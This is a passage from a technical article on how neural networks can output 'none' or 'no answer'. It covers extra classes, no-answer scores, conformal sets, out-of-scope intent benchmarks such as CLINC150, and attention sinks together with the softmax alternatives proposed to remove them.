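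Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, give the extra class a logit that grows faster than a straight line. If g₁, …, g_m are the features in the last hidden layer, the logit is

z_none = w₁g₁² + … + w_m g_m² + b,

where every weight w is positive. An ordinary logit is a weighted sum of the features themselves. When an input moves outward along a line and its features grow in proportion to the distance t, the ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to t, while z_none grows in proportion to t². The positive weights ensure that the squared terms can't cancel. The difference between z_none and each ordinary logit therefore grows without limit, and the probability of "none" approaches 1.

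The proof covers ReLU networks and almost every direction, under a condition on the network's weights similar to the one in Hein and colleagues' theorem. But it doesn't give the distance at which the extra class takes over. Suppose there is a single feature g, an ordinary logit of 3g and an extra logit of 0.1g² − 5. At g = 10 the ordinary logit is 30 and the extra logit is 5, and the extra logit is larger only when g exceeds about 31.6. If a normalisation layer keeps a network's features within fixed limits, neither the runaway confidence nor this guarantee applies.

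Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 assorted images, then tested the networks on noise moved extremely far from the training data. They set each threshold so that 95% of ordinary images passed, and counted how many of the distant inputs also passed. With ordinary softmax, at least 99% did. With a plain extra class, which had the usual linear logit and the same kind of training images, the figure ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the data set and the direction, and varied widely between training runs. With the squared logit, it was 0% in every test.

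For realistic images, the squared logit made much less difference. The table gives the percentage of outside images that passed the same kind of threshold, averaged over six test collections that included some artificial noise.

| Trained on | Ordinary softmax | Plain extra class | Extra class with squared logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10.9 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 70.6 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
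| SVHN (house numbers) | 23.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.1 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 27.5 | 25.9 |

Both versions of the extra class did about equally well, and far better than ordinary softmax. So on realistic images, most of the benefit seems to come from the 300,000 examples and not from the guarantee, which applies only to inputs far from the training data.

### Examples of "none"

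A network with an extra class learns whatever distinguishes that class's training examples from the rest. If those examples are assorted images from the internet, the network may learn to detect images unlike its usual ones. It might then label a badly corrupted photograph of a cat "none", although "cat" is still correct. Rashid and colleagues tested whether confidence still matched accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The match deteriorated most for ordinary softmax, next most for the plain extra class, and less for the version with a squared logit.

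*DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) trains an extra, out-of-scope class for chatbots that sort each user request into one of a list of intents, such as "transfer money" or "set an alarm". It uses two kinds of artificial example: general questions unrelated to the chatbot's job, and blends of two real requests with different intents. If h₁ and h₂ are the lists of numbers that represent those requests inside the network, the blend is θh₁ + (1 − θ)h₂, with θ chosen at random between 0 and 1. The blends lie between the groups of known requests, so training on them makes the network draw tighter boundaries around each group. But a blend of "transfer money" and "check balance" need not correspond to any sentence that a person would write, and if it does, that sentence may still be in scope.

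*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses the training examples that come closest to teaching undefinedness itself. A small classifier proposes three candidate intents, and a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, either picks one or answers that none applies. Each request appears twice in the language model's training data, once with the classifier's candidates and the correct intent as the answer, and once with three randomly chosen incorrect intents and "out of scope" as the answer.

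The request is identical in both copies, so the model cannot get the answer from the request alone and has to compare it with the candidates. The method also needs no out-of-scope requests. Its weakness is that randomly drawn intents are often easy to rule out, whereas a real out-of-scope request may closely resemble one of the candidates.

A network with an extra class can in principle also learn a formal rule. If it is trained to divide small whole numbers, with every problem that has divisor 0 labeled "none", it can learn to check the divisor. This can work even though 1/0 looks ordinary, because the labels are based on the same property that makes it undefined.

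### A no-answer score for passages

The same idea works when the possible answers are phrases in a text. SQuAD 2.0, which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released in 2018, is a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, including more than 50,000 that the paragraph doesn't answer. People wrote these to resemble the answerable questions, so they aren't unusual inputs even though the task is undefined for them. The paragraph for each one also contains a phrase that looks like a plausible answer.

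BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, handles them with a no-answer score. For each token in the paragraph, the network computes one score for being the start of the answer and another for being its end. The score of a phrase is the start score of its first token plus the end score of its last. The network also computes both scores for a special token that stands before the text, and their sum is the no-answer score, s_null. If s_best is the score of the best phrase, the program answers only when

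s_best > s_null + τ.

For example, if the best phrase scores 6.2 and s_null is 5.8, the program prints the phrase when τ is 0 and gives no answer when τ is 1. Developers choose τ by trying values on a separate set of questions. During training, the correct start and end for an unanswerable question are both the special token, so s_null works like the logit of an extra class.

s_null depends on both the question and the paragraph, unlike a fixed logit. The network can therefore respond to a mismatch between them, such as a question about a train's arrival when the paragraph gives only its departure. But the network can also learn the question writers' habits. Writers often made a question unanswerable by adding a negation or swapping a name, and a network that relies on such clues may do worse on questions from real users.

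### Scores that need not sum to one

Softmax makes the classes compete for a fixed total of probability. A classifier can instead give each class its own yes-or-no output with the sigmoid function,

p_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k)).

Applying a sigmoid to each logit separately turns 2, 1 and 0 into 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, while −8, −9 and −10 all become less than 0.0004. The program declines to answer if every class falls below its threshold. The outputs can also sum to more than one, which makes sense for a photograph that shows both a cat and a dog but is contradictory if only one label can be correct.

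When each class has its own sigmoid output, the training loss for a photograph of a cat is −log p_cat − log(1 − p_dog) − log(1 − p_rabbit). Adding the same number to every logit changes this loss, unlike the softmax loss, so training determines the logits' overall level. DOC, a text classification method, combines sigmoid outputs with a separate threshold for each class.

Sigmoid outputs can be trained without examples of "none", but a cat output trained on cats, dogs and rabbits only learns to separate cats from the other two. It computes a weighted sum of the features and classifies every input on one side of a flat boundary as a cat, however far the input is from the boundary. If a chair's features lie on that side, the network classifies the chair as a cat, and the output approaches 1 as the features move farther from the boundary.

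The energy score uses the total that softmax divides away:

E = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The energy E is −2.41 for logits of 2, 1 and 0, and 7.59 for logits of −8, −9 and −10. The program declines to answer if E is above a threshold. E also determines the probability of the extra class with a fixed logit, p_none = 1/(1 + exp(−E)). Both scores rank inputs in the same order, so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other, and both fail on the same inputs.

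An engineer can calculate the energy of an existing softmax classifier without retraining it, but softmax training does not fix the level that the energy measures. The engineer can also continue training with a penalty for energy that is too high on listed-class images or too low on outside images. Rashid and colleagues also tested this version. On realistic outside images, its pass rate for CIFAR-10 was 15.6%, compared with 12.0% for a squared-logit network that they had also trained in two stages. On extremely distant inputs, its pass rate was 100% for four of the five data sets.

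Oursland interprets this formula geometrically. If each logit is the negative of a distance d_k from the input to a class, then E lies between the smallest distance minus log K and the smallest distance itself, so it is a smoothed distance to the nearest class. Logits of −8, −9 and −10 correspond to distances of 8, 9 and 10, and the energy is 7.59, just below the smallest distance. This interpretation fails for a logit of 2, because a distance cannot be −2. An ordinary linear layer puts no lower limit on these distances, so a faraway input can seem closer to a class than any training example.

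Using real distances removes that problem. In the output layer of Herta and Voigt, each class has a fixed point called a prototype, and the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(−β · d_k),

where d_k is the distance from the network's output to prototype k, and β controls how fast the probability falls. An output exactly on the cat prototype gets a probability of 1 for cat. If the prototypes lie at distance 1 from the centre along separate axes and β is 3, an output at the centre gets 0.05 for each class. With three classes, that leaves 0.85 unassigned. Training simply minimises the distance from each example to the correct prototype.

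Herta and Voigt reached 98.80% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 98.78% with softmax. They also trained a network on some ImageNet classes and showed it photographs from classes they had left out. Most of these photographs got low probabilities for every class. But training only moves the outputs for cats towards the cat prototype. It doesn't keep the outputs for chairs away from it. If the network's features for a chair resemble those for a cat, the output for the chair will also be near the cat prototype.

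Other methods measure distances among the features of an existing network. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the average of a class in units of that class's spread, so a given gap counts for more in a direction where the class varies little. The spread is hard to estimate from few examples. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) compares scores on a set of requests with five examples per intent. It reports how often each score ranks a random outside request as more foreign than a random known one. The rate was 85.1% for the plain Mahalanobis distance, 94.4% for the best corrected version and 93.9% for the energy score. The difference between the last two is much smaller than the variation between runs.

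Distance from the training data mainly measures how unusual an input is, not whether it has an answer. Among pairs of whole numbers, (1, 0) lies midway between (1, −1) and (1, 1), so nothing about its position suggests that 1/0 is undefined. A crayon drawing of a cat may lie far from every photograph of a cat but still belong to the class. Rashid and colleagues also tested a method that fits Gaussian distributions to the features of each class. It accepted no extremely distant inputs, but for CIFAR-10 it accepted 38.0% of realistic outside images, compared with 6.0% for their extra class. However, only the extra class was trained with outside images.

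When a language model classifies text, its scores for the labels also don't sum to one, because each score is the probability of the label as a piece of text. When every listed label is very improbable, the total is close to zero. But the formulas that Cook and Song compare normalise the scores over the listed labels, which discards the total, as softmax does. Even without this step, a low total would be an imperfect sign of an undefined input, because the models sometimes gave a higher probability to beginning with "Answer:" or a bullet point, which lowers the probability of every label even when one is correct.

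### Sets of labels that may be empty

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single one. It needs a trained classifier and a calibration set, which is a collection of labelled examples that the classifier didn't train on. Each pair of an input and a label gets a score for how badly they fit, such as one minus the label's softmax probability. For n calibration examples and a permitted error rate α, let q be the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ when the scores of the correct labels run from lowest to highest. (The brackets mean rounding up.) For a new input x, the set contains every label whose misfit score is at most q:

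C(x) = {y : score(x, y) ≤ q}.

With 99 calibration photographs and α = 0.1, q is the 90th lowest score. If the new photograph comes from the same source as these 99, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and the set contains the correct label at least that often. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, though the sets may then be large.

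Suppose q is 0.45, so the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.55. Probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 give the set {cat}. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 give an empty set, although the photograph probably shows a cat or a dog. With this misfit score, the set is empty when the top probability is below a threshold, so using an empty set to report that no class applies has the same weakness as Chow's rule. If q were 0.6, the second photograph would get {cat, dog}, which describes the ambiguity better. But with three classes, the set can never be empty if q is two thirds or more, because the top softmax probability is always at least one third.

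An empty set is more informative if the score measures how well each class fits on its own. Suppose the misfit score is the distance to a class's prototype, and the engineer sets a separate limit for each class from that class's calibration examples. If a chair lies beyond all the limits, its set is empty because no class fits. An input between two overlapping classes gets both labels, and a dialogue program can then ask the user which one they meant. Rashwan and colleagues describe a system called CICC that asks clarifying questions in this way when it is uncertain, with statistical guarantees on coverage.

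The guarantee limits false alarms to at most 10% of well-defined inputs from the same source, because an empty set never contains the correct label. It gives no assurance about chairs, because it concerns the probability that the set contains the correct label, and a chair has no correct label. A classifier that returned {cat} for every chair could still satisfy it. The 90% is also an average over inputs, so the success rate for some kinds of photograph may be much lower. The guarantee no longer applies if the new photographs come from a different source, such as a different camera.

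An engineer could add "none" to the labels and include undefined inputs in the calibration set. The guarantee then covers undefined inputs, but only weakly if they are rare. If 5% of the calibration examples are undefined and the permitted error rate is 10%, the prediction sets could omit "none" for every undefined input and still meet the target. With a separate 10% error limit for "none", the prediction sets must include it for at least 90% of undefined inputs like those in the calibration set, but the guarantee still doesn't cover new kinds of undefined input.

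### CLINC150, a test with out-of-scope requests

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes two common ways to test these designs. In open-set recognition, researchers leave some classes out of training and use them as the unknown inputs. In out-of-distribution detection, they usually take the unknown inputs from another data set. These inputs often look different in ways unrelated to the labels, so a detector can do well by measuring how unusual an input looks.

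CLINC150 avoids that shortcut. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) collected 22,500 short requests covering 150 intents in ten areas, such as banking and travel, and 1,200 requests that match none of them. Paid workers wrote both kinds in the same style. For example, "Send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" is in scope, while "create a contact labeled mom" is not. Some out-of-scope requests were failed attempts to write in-scope ones. Others came from prompts meant to elicit them, but only about 69% of the results were out of scope, so people who knew all the intents had to check them.

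Each intent has 100 requests for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. Of the out-of-scope requests, 100 are for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Larson and colleagues tried an extra class, a confidence threshold, and two-stage systems that first decide whether a request is in scope. They measured each system's accuracy on in-scope requests and its recall, the share of out-of-scope requests it identified. The two-stage systems had a recall of at most 52.8%.

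In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) repeated the test with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models. They gave Claude the list of intents and permission to answer "out of scope", but no training examples.

| System | In-scope accuracy (%) | Out-of-scope recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, extra class, 100 out-of-scope examples (2019) | 96.9 | 40.3 |
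| BERT, confidence threshold (2019) | 96.2 | 52.3 |
| BERT, extra class, 250 out-of-scope examples (2019) | 96.7 | 59.2 |
| Rasa, extra class, 250 out-of-scope examples (2019) | 90.9 | 66.0 |
| RoBERTa, extra class, 250 out-of-scope examples (2026) | 96.0 | 58.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, list of intents only (2026) | 89.2 | 85.6 |

In the 2019 results, the recall of an extra class depended heavily on the number of out-of-scope training examples. Adding 150 of them raised BERT's recall from 40.3% to 59.2% with almost no loss of in-scope accuracy. Rasa, a chatbot toolkit, had the highest recall in those results, at 66.0%. When out-of-scope examples were scarce, BERT did better with a threshold than with the extra class, but thresholds were erratic for some other classifiers. Rasa's recall with a threshold, for example, fell from 31.2% to 1.0% when Larson and colleagues halved the in-scope training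 data.

Claude identified many more out-of-scope requests than RoBERTa, but it also wrongly rejected more valid ones. Judging by the published scores, about 98% of RoBERTa's "out of scope" answers were correct, against about 84% of Claude's. So Claude identified more out-of-scope requests partly because it rejected requests more readily. This may be worthwhile for a chatbot, because a needless refusal makes the user try again, while choosing the wrong intent can trigger the wrong action.

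Rodrigues and Vas also divided the 150 intents between two imaginary apps. RoBERTa, trained on the first app's 75 intents, scored 0% on the second app's requests because its output layer had no labels for them. Claude, given the second app's list in its prompt, scored 93.9%. Changing the list of labels changes which requests fit none of them, and a prompted model can adjust without retraining.

Many newer papers change the test by treating only a quarter, half or three quarters of the intents as known. The remaining intents count as out of scope, along with the original out-of-scope requests. These papers report F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of "out of scope" answers that are correct. Their results can't be compared with the recall figures above.

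| Method | 25% of intents known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "out of scope" | 89 | 75 | 58 |
| Softmax threshold | 59.3 | 63.7 | 63.9 |
| One sigmoid per class (DOC) | 90.8 | 87.5 | 83.9 |
| Extra class with artificial examples | 90.3 | 84.3 | 79.6 |
| Learned boundary around each class (DA-ADB) | 93.2 | 90.1 | 86.0 |
| Two clusters per class (Xu and colleagues) | 95.0 | 92.0 | 87.1 |
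| Extra class and threshold (Rashwan and colleagues) | 98.6 | 96.5 | 92.5 |

The first row follows from the make-up of the test. When a quarter of the intents are known, 4,560 of the 5,700 test requests are out of scope, so a program that rejects everything has an F1 score of about 89. The softmax threshold scores much lower, and even 90.8 is only a small improvement. The 75% column is more informative, and in it the methods with an explicit boundary or extra class score well above the softmax threshold.

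Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) introduced the cluster method in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*. It represents each intent by two cluster centres and gives each cluster a radius r = μ + λσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its members' distances from the centre. The method treats a request as out of scope if it lies outside every cluster. A larger λ gives larger radii, and the group tuned λ using some out-of-scope examples. Xu and colleagues divided the data differently from Rashwan and colleagues, so small differences between their scores may mean little. Xu's system was much worse at naming the known intents, with an F1 score of 66.3 when 75% of the intents were known, against 93.2 for Rashwan and colleagues.

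Rashwan and colleagues combine an extra class with a threshold of 0.7 on the top probability. Much of their success seems to come from the features rather than the output formula. On BANKING77, a collection of banking requests, they replaced a component they had adapted to chatbot requests with a general-purpose one. With a quarter of the intents known, the F1 score fell from 95.6 to 89.8 for out-of-scope requests and from 90.8 to 65.6 for known intents.

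Other results on CLINC150 also show that the choice of design alone doesn't decide the outcome. *AutoIntent* (2025) reports that a tool with carefully tuned thresholds beat tools that used an extra class, though the tools also differed in other ways. *Exponential Capacity in Multilayer Hetero-Associative Neural Networks* (2026) tests a network that retrieves the stored intent closest to a request. The network's confidence scored 0.513 at separating in-scope from out-of-scope requests, where guessing scores 0.5.

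Requests from real users are harder. Zaera and colleagues tested their system on 6,492 requests to a company's live chatbot, which people had sorted into 42 intents. When the language model made every final decision, training it on the paired examples raised out-of-scope recall from 40.3% to 69.8%. Only about half of the requests it labeled "out of scope" were actually out of scope, both before and after training.

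## Attention heads that have nothing to attend to

A transformer, the network behind current language models, applies softmax many times before its output layer, in components called attention heads. A head brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. For each token, it computes three lists of numbers, called a query q, a key k and a value v. The score of token j for the current token i is z_j = q_i · k_j / √d, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and summing, and d is the length of the lists. Softmax turns the scores of the current token and all earlier ones into weights a₁, …, a_i. The head's output is the weighted sum a₁v₁ + … + a_i v_i. After one more multiplication, the layer adds this output to the numbers that represent the current token.

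Many attention heads are specialised. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes two that other researchers found. One, in Google's Gemma 7B, responds to apostrophes. The other, in Meta's Llama 2-7B, is active on computer code and inactive on Wikipedia text. Such a head has nothing to contribute for most tokens, so its operation is a partial function. The best output for those tokens is a list of zeros, because adding zeros leaves the token unchanged.

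Softmax makes it hard for an attention head to add nothing, because the weights have to sum to one. Miller (2023) points out in *Attention Is Off By One* that if all k tokens have equally low scores, each still gets a weight of 1/k. The head then adds an average of irrelevant values to the token it is processing. Miller argues that softmax suits choosing among alternatives, but not deciding whether to add anything.

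### How a sink gives an output near zero

A head can avoid this by putting nearly all its weight on a token whose value is close to zero until another token becomes relevant. Suppose the first token in a text has the value (0.01, 0) and the next two have the values (3, 1) and (−1, 4). Equal weights would give an output of (0.67, 1.67). But if the first token's score is 6 and the other two scores are 0, the first token gets 99.5% of the weight and the output is about (0.015, 0.012). If the second token becomes relevant and its score rises to 12, it gets 99.8% of the weight and the output is close to (3, 1).

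A token that attracts this much weight while contributing little is called an attention sink. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the sink in LLaMA2-7B attracts this weight with scores that are only slightly positive, because many of the other scores are negative.

The sink's value has to be small for this to work. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove a bound on it. If the sink gets a weight of at least 1 − ε, the output has length at most δ, and no value is longer than V, then the length of the sink's value is at most

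(δ + εV) / (1 − ε).

The other tokens have a total weight of at most ε, so they can cancel at most εV of the sink's contribution. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and V = 5, the sink's value vector has length at most about 0.10.

A head could also output zero by spreading its weight over values that cancel, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Fesser and colleagues trained a single head to return zero for some random tokens and to copy the rest. In every run, the head learned a sink rather than cancellation. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, prove that a sink is necessary when the other values cannot cancel. If the sink's value has length at most c₀, and every other value has a component of at least c₁ in a common direction, then an output of length at most δ requires a sink weight of at least (c₁ − δ)/(c₀ + c₁). For c₀ = 0.1, c₁ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the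 sink must receive at least 86% of the weight.

The sink is usually the first token, because it is the only one that every other token can attend to. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that the first token received 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium, an older language model. They then trained a model in which the first ten tokens could all attend to one another, and attention concentrated on the fifth token instead.

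### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo proves that for at least one task sinks are unavoidable, not just a by-product of training. Each input is a sequence of L tokens. The first is a fixed start token, one later token is a trigger, and the rest are ordinary. Each token is a list of numbers. Three entries mark the token's kind, and the others hold random content, except in the start token, where they are zero. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens after the start token, up to and including the trigger. At every other position it must output zero.

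The main theorem covers a single softmax head whose only information about position is the start marker. It assumes at least four tokens, at least five numbers per token, and content drawn independently from a distribution with bounded density, so exact values are unlikely to recur. For any small ε and δ, if the model's worst-case error is small enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ it puts weight of at least 1 − ε on the start token at every position except the trigger.

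The proof runs as follows:

1. At the first position, the head can attend only to the start token and must output zero, so the start token's value is close to zero.
2. If an ordinary token x comes second, the output is almost exactly x's weight times x's value. This must also be close to zero, so either the weight or the value is small. Adding more tokens can only lower x's weight.
3. Suppose that ordinary tokens keep a substantial share of the weight in a substantial share of sequences. Many of them must then have values close to zero, including two tokens, z and z′, that differ clearly in just one content entry.
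4. Place z between the start token and a trigger, and then replace it with z′. The correct averages differ by (z − z′)/2. But the values of z and z′ are both near zero, so both outputs are close to multiples of the trigger's value. By choosing a content entry that does not lie along that value, one gets two correct answers that the head cannot both approximate.

The head needs the values of ordinary tokens at the trigger, so it cannot make those tokens harmless by shrinking their values. For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that, with high probability, at least one layer has a sink at one or more positions away from the trigger.

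The result also holds for other formulas if the total weight never falls below some fixed positive amount and adding a token never raises the weight of an existing one. ReLU attention, which replaces softmax with max(z_j, 0)/n, where n is the number of tokens so far excluding the start token, does not meet the first condition. Suppose that at the trigger the start token scores 0 and all other tokens score 1, while at every other position all scores are 0. The head then returns the exact average at the trigger and exactly zero elsewhere, with no weight on the start token.

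Ran-Milo trained both kinds of model on sequences of 16 tokens. In 1,000 test sequences with the trigger in eighth place, the softmax head put almost all its weight on the start token at every position except the trigger's. The ReLU head reached similar accuracy with almost no weight on the start token. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads, some heads had strong sinks and at least one had none, while the ReLU version had no sinks. The task is artificial, and an explicit marker makes the trigger easy to recognise, but it resembles the task of the apostrophe head, which puts its weight on the start token when there is no apostrophe.

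### Formulas that allow a head to output nothing

Most language models work well with sinks. The main reason to remove them is that they tend to occur with extremely large numbers inside the network, which make it hard to compress a model by storing its numbers with fewer digits.

Miller proposed adding 1 to the softmax denominator, as an extra class with a fixed logit of 0 does in an output layer. This is equivalent to adding an imaginary token whose score and value are both zero. A learned sink logit b replaces the 1 with exp(b), so each head can have its own threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss and the model MiMo-V2-Flash use such a term, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies. *Softpick* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2025) instead subtracts 1 from each exponential and replaces negative results with zero. Sigmoid attention weights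 each token separately. A gate leaves softmax unchanged but multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current token.

The table compares the total weight for three tokens under each formula, where S is the sum of exp(z_j) over all the tokens.

| Method | Weight of token i | Total for scores 2, 1, 0 | Total for scores −8, −9, −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
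| Softmax | exp(z_i) / S | 1 | 1 |
| Softmax plus one | exp(z_i) / (1 + S) | 0.917 | 0.0005 |
| Learned sink logit, with b = 2 | exp(z_i) / (exp(b) + S) | 0.601 | 0.00007 |
| Softpick | max(exp(z_i) − 1, 0) / sum of \|exp(z_j) − 1\| | 1 | 0 |
| Sigmoid attention | 1 / (1 + exp(−z_i)) | 2.11 | 0.0005 |
| Gate on the output | g · exp(z_i) / S | g | g |

Softpick can give weights of exactly zero. Negative scores add nothing to the numerator but still count in the denominator, so the weights can sum to less than one. Su and colleagues give a different formula for Softpick, which subtracts a threshold from ordinary softmax weights.

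### Effects on sinks and on quality

Su and colleagues credit softmax plus one with cutting first-token attention from 65% to 3.3%. The figures come from Kaul and colleagues, but their 1.4-billion-parameter model also used a new training algorithm called OrthoAdam. The percentages measure how often the first token gets more weight than any other token, across all heads and positions, not its share of attention.

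A smaller experiment by Kaul and colleagues isolates the effect of softmax plus one. In a model with 130 million parameters, it reduced how often the first token received the most attention from 53% to 2%, and that token's share of all attention from 46% to 4%. The model predicted text equally well with the change. So the survey's figure is misattributed, but softmax plus one did remove most of the sink behaviour in that model.

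It was less effective in a comparison by Zuhri and colleagues, who trained models with 340 million parameters. They measured the sink rate, the percentage of heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds a threshold.

| Attention method | Sink rate (%), threshold 0.2 | Sink rate (%), threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 47.97 | 34.89 |
| Rectified softmax that still sums to one | 33.08 | 25.60 |
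| Softmax plus one | 24.38 | 16.36 |
| Learned sink logit, as in gpt-oss | 19.34 | 8.78 |
| Gated attention | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| Softpick | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The second row supports the explanation based on the total weight. That method can give individual tokens a weight of zero, but the remaining weights still sum to one, and most of the sinks remain. The runs lasted only 10,000 training steps, too few for useful tests of quality, and the two groups used different models and measures. The table is therefore better evidence for the ranking than for how many sinks would remain in a fully trained model.

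Zuhri and colleagues also trained softmax and Softpick models for longer. At 340 million parameters, Softpick lowered the sink rate from 63% to 0% (at the 0.3 threshold) and did about as well as softmax on standard tests. At 1.8 billion parameters, it again removed every sink, but accuracy fell from 72.7% to 68.6% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 49.4% to 43.5% on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage.

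One possible cause is that irrelevant tokens dilute the weight of relevant ones. Suppose one token has a score of 3 and a thousand others have a score of −5. Softmax gives the relevant token 75% of the weight. Softpick gives it only 1.9%, because each irrelevant token adds almost 1 to the denominator. Another possible cause is that some heads stop working. At the end of training, 21% of the heads in the larger model output practically zero for at least 95% of tokens, and switching them off barely affected the model. In the smaller model, 9% of heads met the same definition, but switching them off made text prediction much worse. A head that is nearly always inactive can therefore still matter for the few tokens where it is active.

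Gates have improved model quality as well as reducing attention sinks. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of gate in models with 15 billion parameters.

| Gate | Attention on the first token (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 6.026 |
| One for each number in a head's output | 4.8 | 5.761 |
| One for each head | 7.3 | 5.792 |
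| Shared by all heads | 30.1 | 5.801 |
| On the values, before the weighted sum | 29.7 | 5.820 |
| Same for every input | 36.4 | 5.917 |
| Limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1 | 5.900 |

The last row fits the theorem well. Its gate never falls below 0.5, so it cannot turn a head off, and the sink remained almost as strong as without a gate. The gates that removed the sink were separate for each head and depended on the current token. A head needs both properties if its operation applies to only some tokens.

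Removing sinks does not seem to be the main reason gates improve quality. With the shared gate, much of the sink remained, yet perplexity was almost as good as with one gate per head. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the extra flexibility that a gate adds between two multiplications. They found a larger difference between gated and ungated models when they extended smaller models to inputs of 128,000 tokens, four times the training length. On RULER, which tests finding and using information in long texts, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. At the training length, the two scored nearly the same. Su and colleagues report that Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use gates of this kind.

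Some attention sinks spread information instead of letting a head do nothing. In image transformers, Fesser and colleagues found some sinks with value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length and others with value vectors of ordinary length. The sinks with ordinary value vectors send the same information to many parts of the image. Adding gates eliminated the sinks with tiny value vectors but increased the number that spread information. A sink rate includes both kinds, so a high rate alone does not show how many heads are inactive.

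### What an inactive head reveals

Other parts of the network can also use the weight that softmax plus one withholds from the real tokens, 1/(1 + S). Luo and colleagues do this in a transformer whose later layers control how much they take from each earlier layer. They average the missing weight over the heads in each layer and treat a higher average than in other layers as a signal that the heads have nothing to add, so later layers take less from that layer.

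This signal concerns one operation at one token, and it is common in ordinary text. The average gate value was only 0.116 in the best gated model of Qiu and colleagues. A head that works on computer code would probably be inactive both for "Who was king of France in 1950?" and for the same question about 1750, which has an answer. A head that connects "king" with "France" would have something to attend to in both questions.

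Even if every head returned zero for the last token of the question, the token's own vector would still pass to the next layer, and the model would still produce a next token.

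## How a text generator can express that a question has no answer

A language model can already represent "undefined" by writing a sentence such as "France had no king in 1950". But this sentence consists of ordinary words, and at every step the model divides probability between those words and the words of ordinary answers.

### One token at a time

A text generator writes one token at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, a decoding rule chooses one token, and the program adds it to the text. The text ends when the rule chooses an end-of-text token. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated from the question and the tokens before it. Suppose the question is "What is 1/0?", and the model gives "It" a probability of 0.15, "is" a probability of 0.9 after "It", and "undefined" a probability of 0.8 after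 "It is". The probability that a reply begins "It is undefined" is then 0.15 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.108.

The simplest decoding rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. The table gives invented probabilities for the first token of the reply.

| First token | Probability | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | "0" |
| Undefined | 0.25 | "Undefined" |
| Division | 0.20 | "Division by zero is undefined" |
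| It | 0.15 | "It is undefined" |
| All others | 0.10 | Various |

The three openings that usually lead to the correct verdict have a total probability of 0.60, twice that of "0". Greedy decoding still prints "0" because the verdict's probability is split among several wordings. Sampling tokens in proportion to their probabilities produces "0" 30% of the time.

The first token affects everything after it. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) analyses decoding rules that choose tokens in order, in a single pass, and never change one already chosen. After "0", the model is continuing a text whose answer is 0. The most likely next token is probably the end-of-text token, a full stop, or a word such as "because" that starts a justification. The model can still write "0 is a convention in some software, but 1/0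 is undefined", since every token keeps a positive probability. But few texts continue a bare answer this way, and a program that reads only the first token has already recorded the 0.

Other openings, such as "The answer is", can still be followed by either "0" or "undefined". When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the choice comes even later, and a sentence such as "the divisor is zero" can raise the probability of "undefined" before the answer begins.

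### Text that never ends

In the theory of computation, a program's output is undefined for an input if the program runs forever on it. For example, a program could search for 1/0 by testing whether 0 × 0 = 1, then whether 1 × 0 = 1, then whether 2 × 0 = 1, and so on. It never finds a quotient, so it never stops. It never prints "undefined" either, so someone can't tell just by watching it run whether the next test will succeed.

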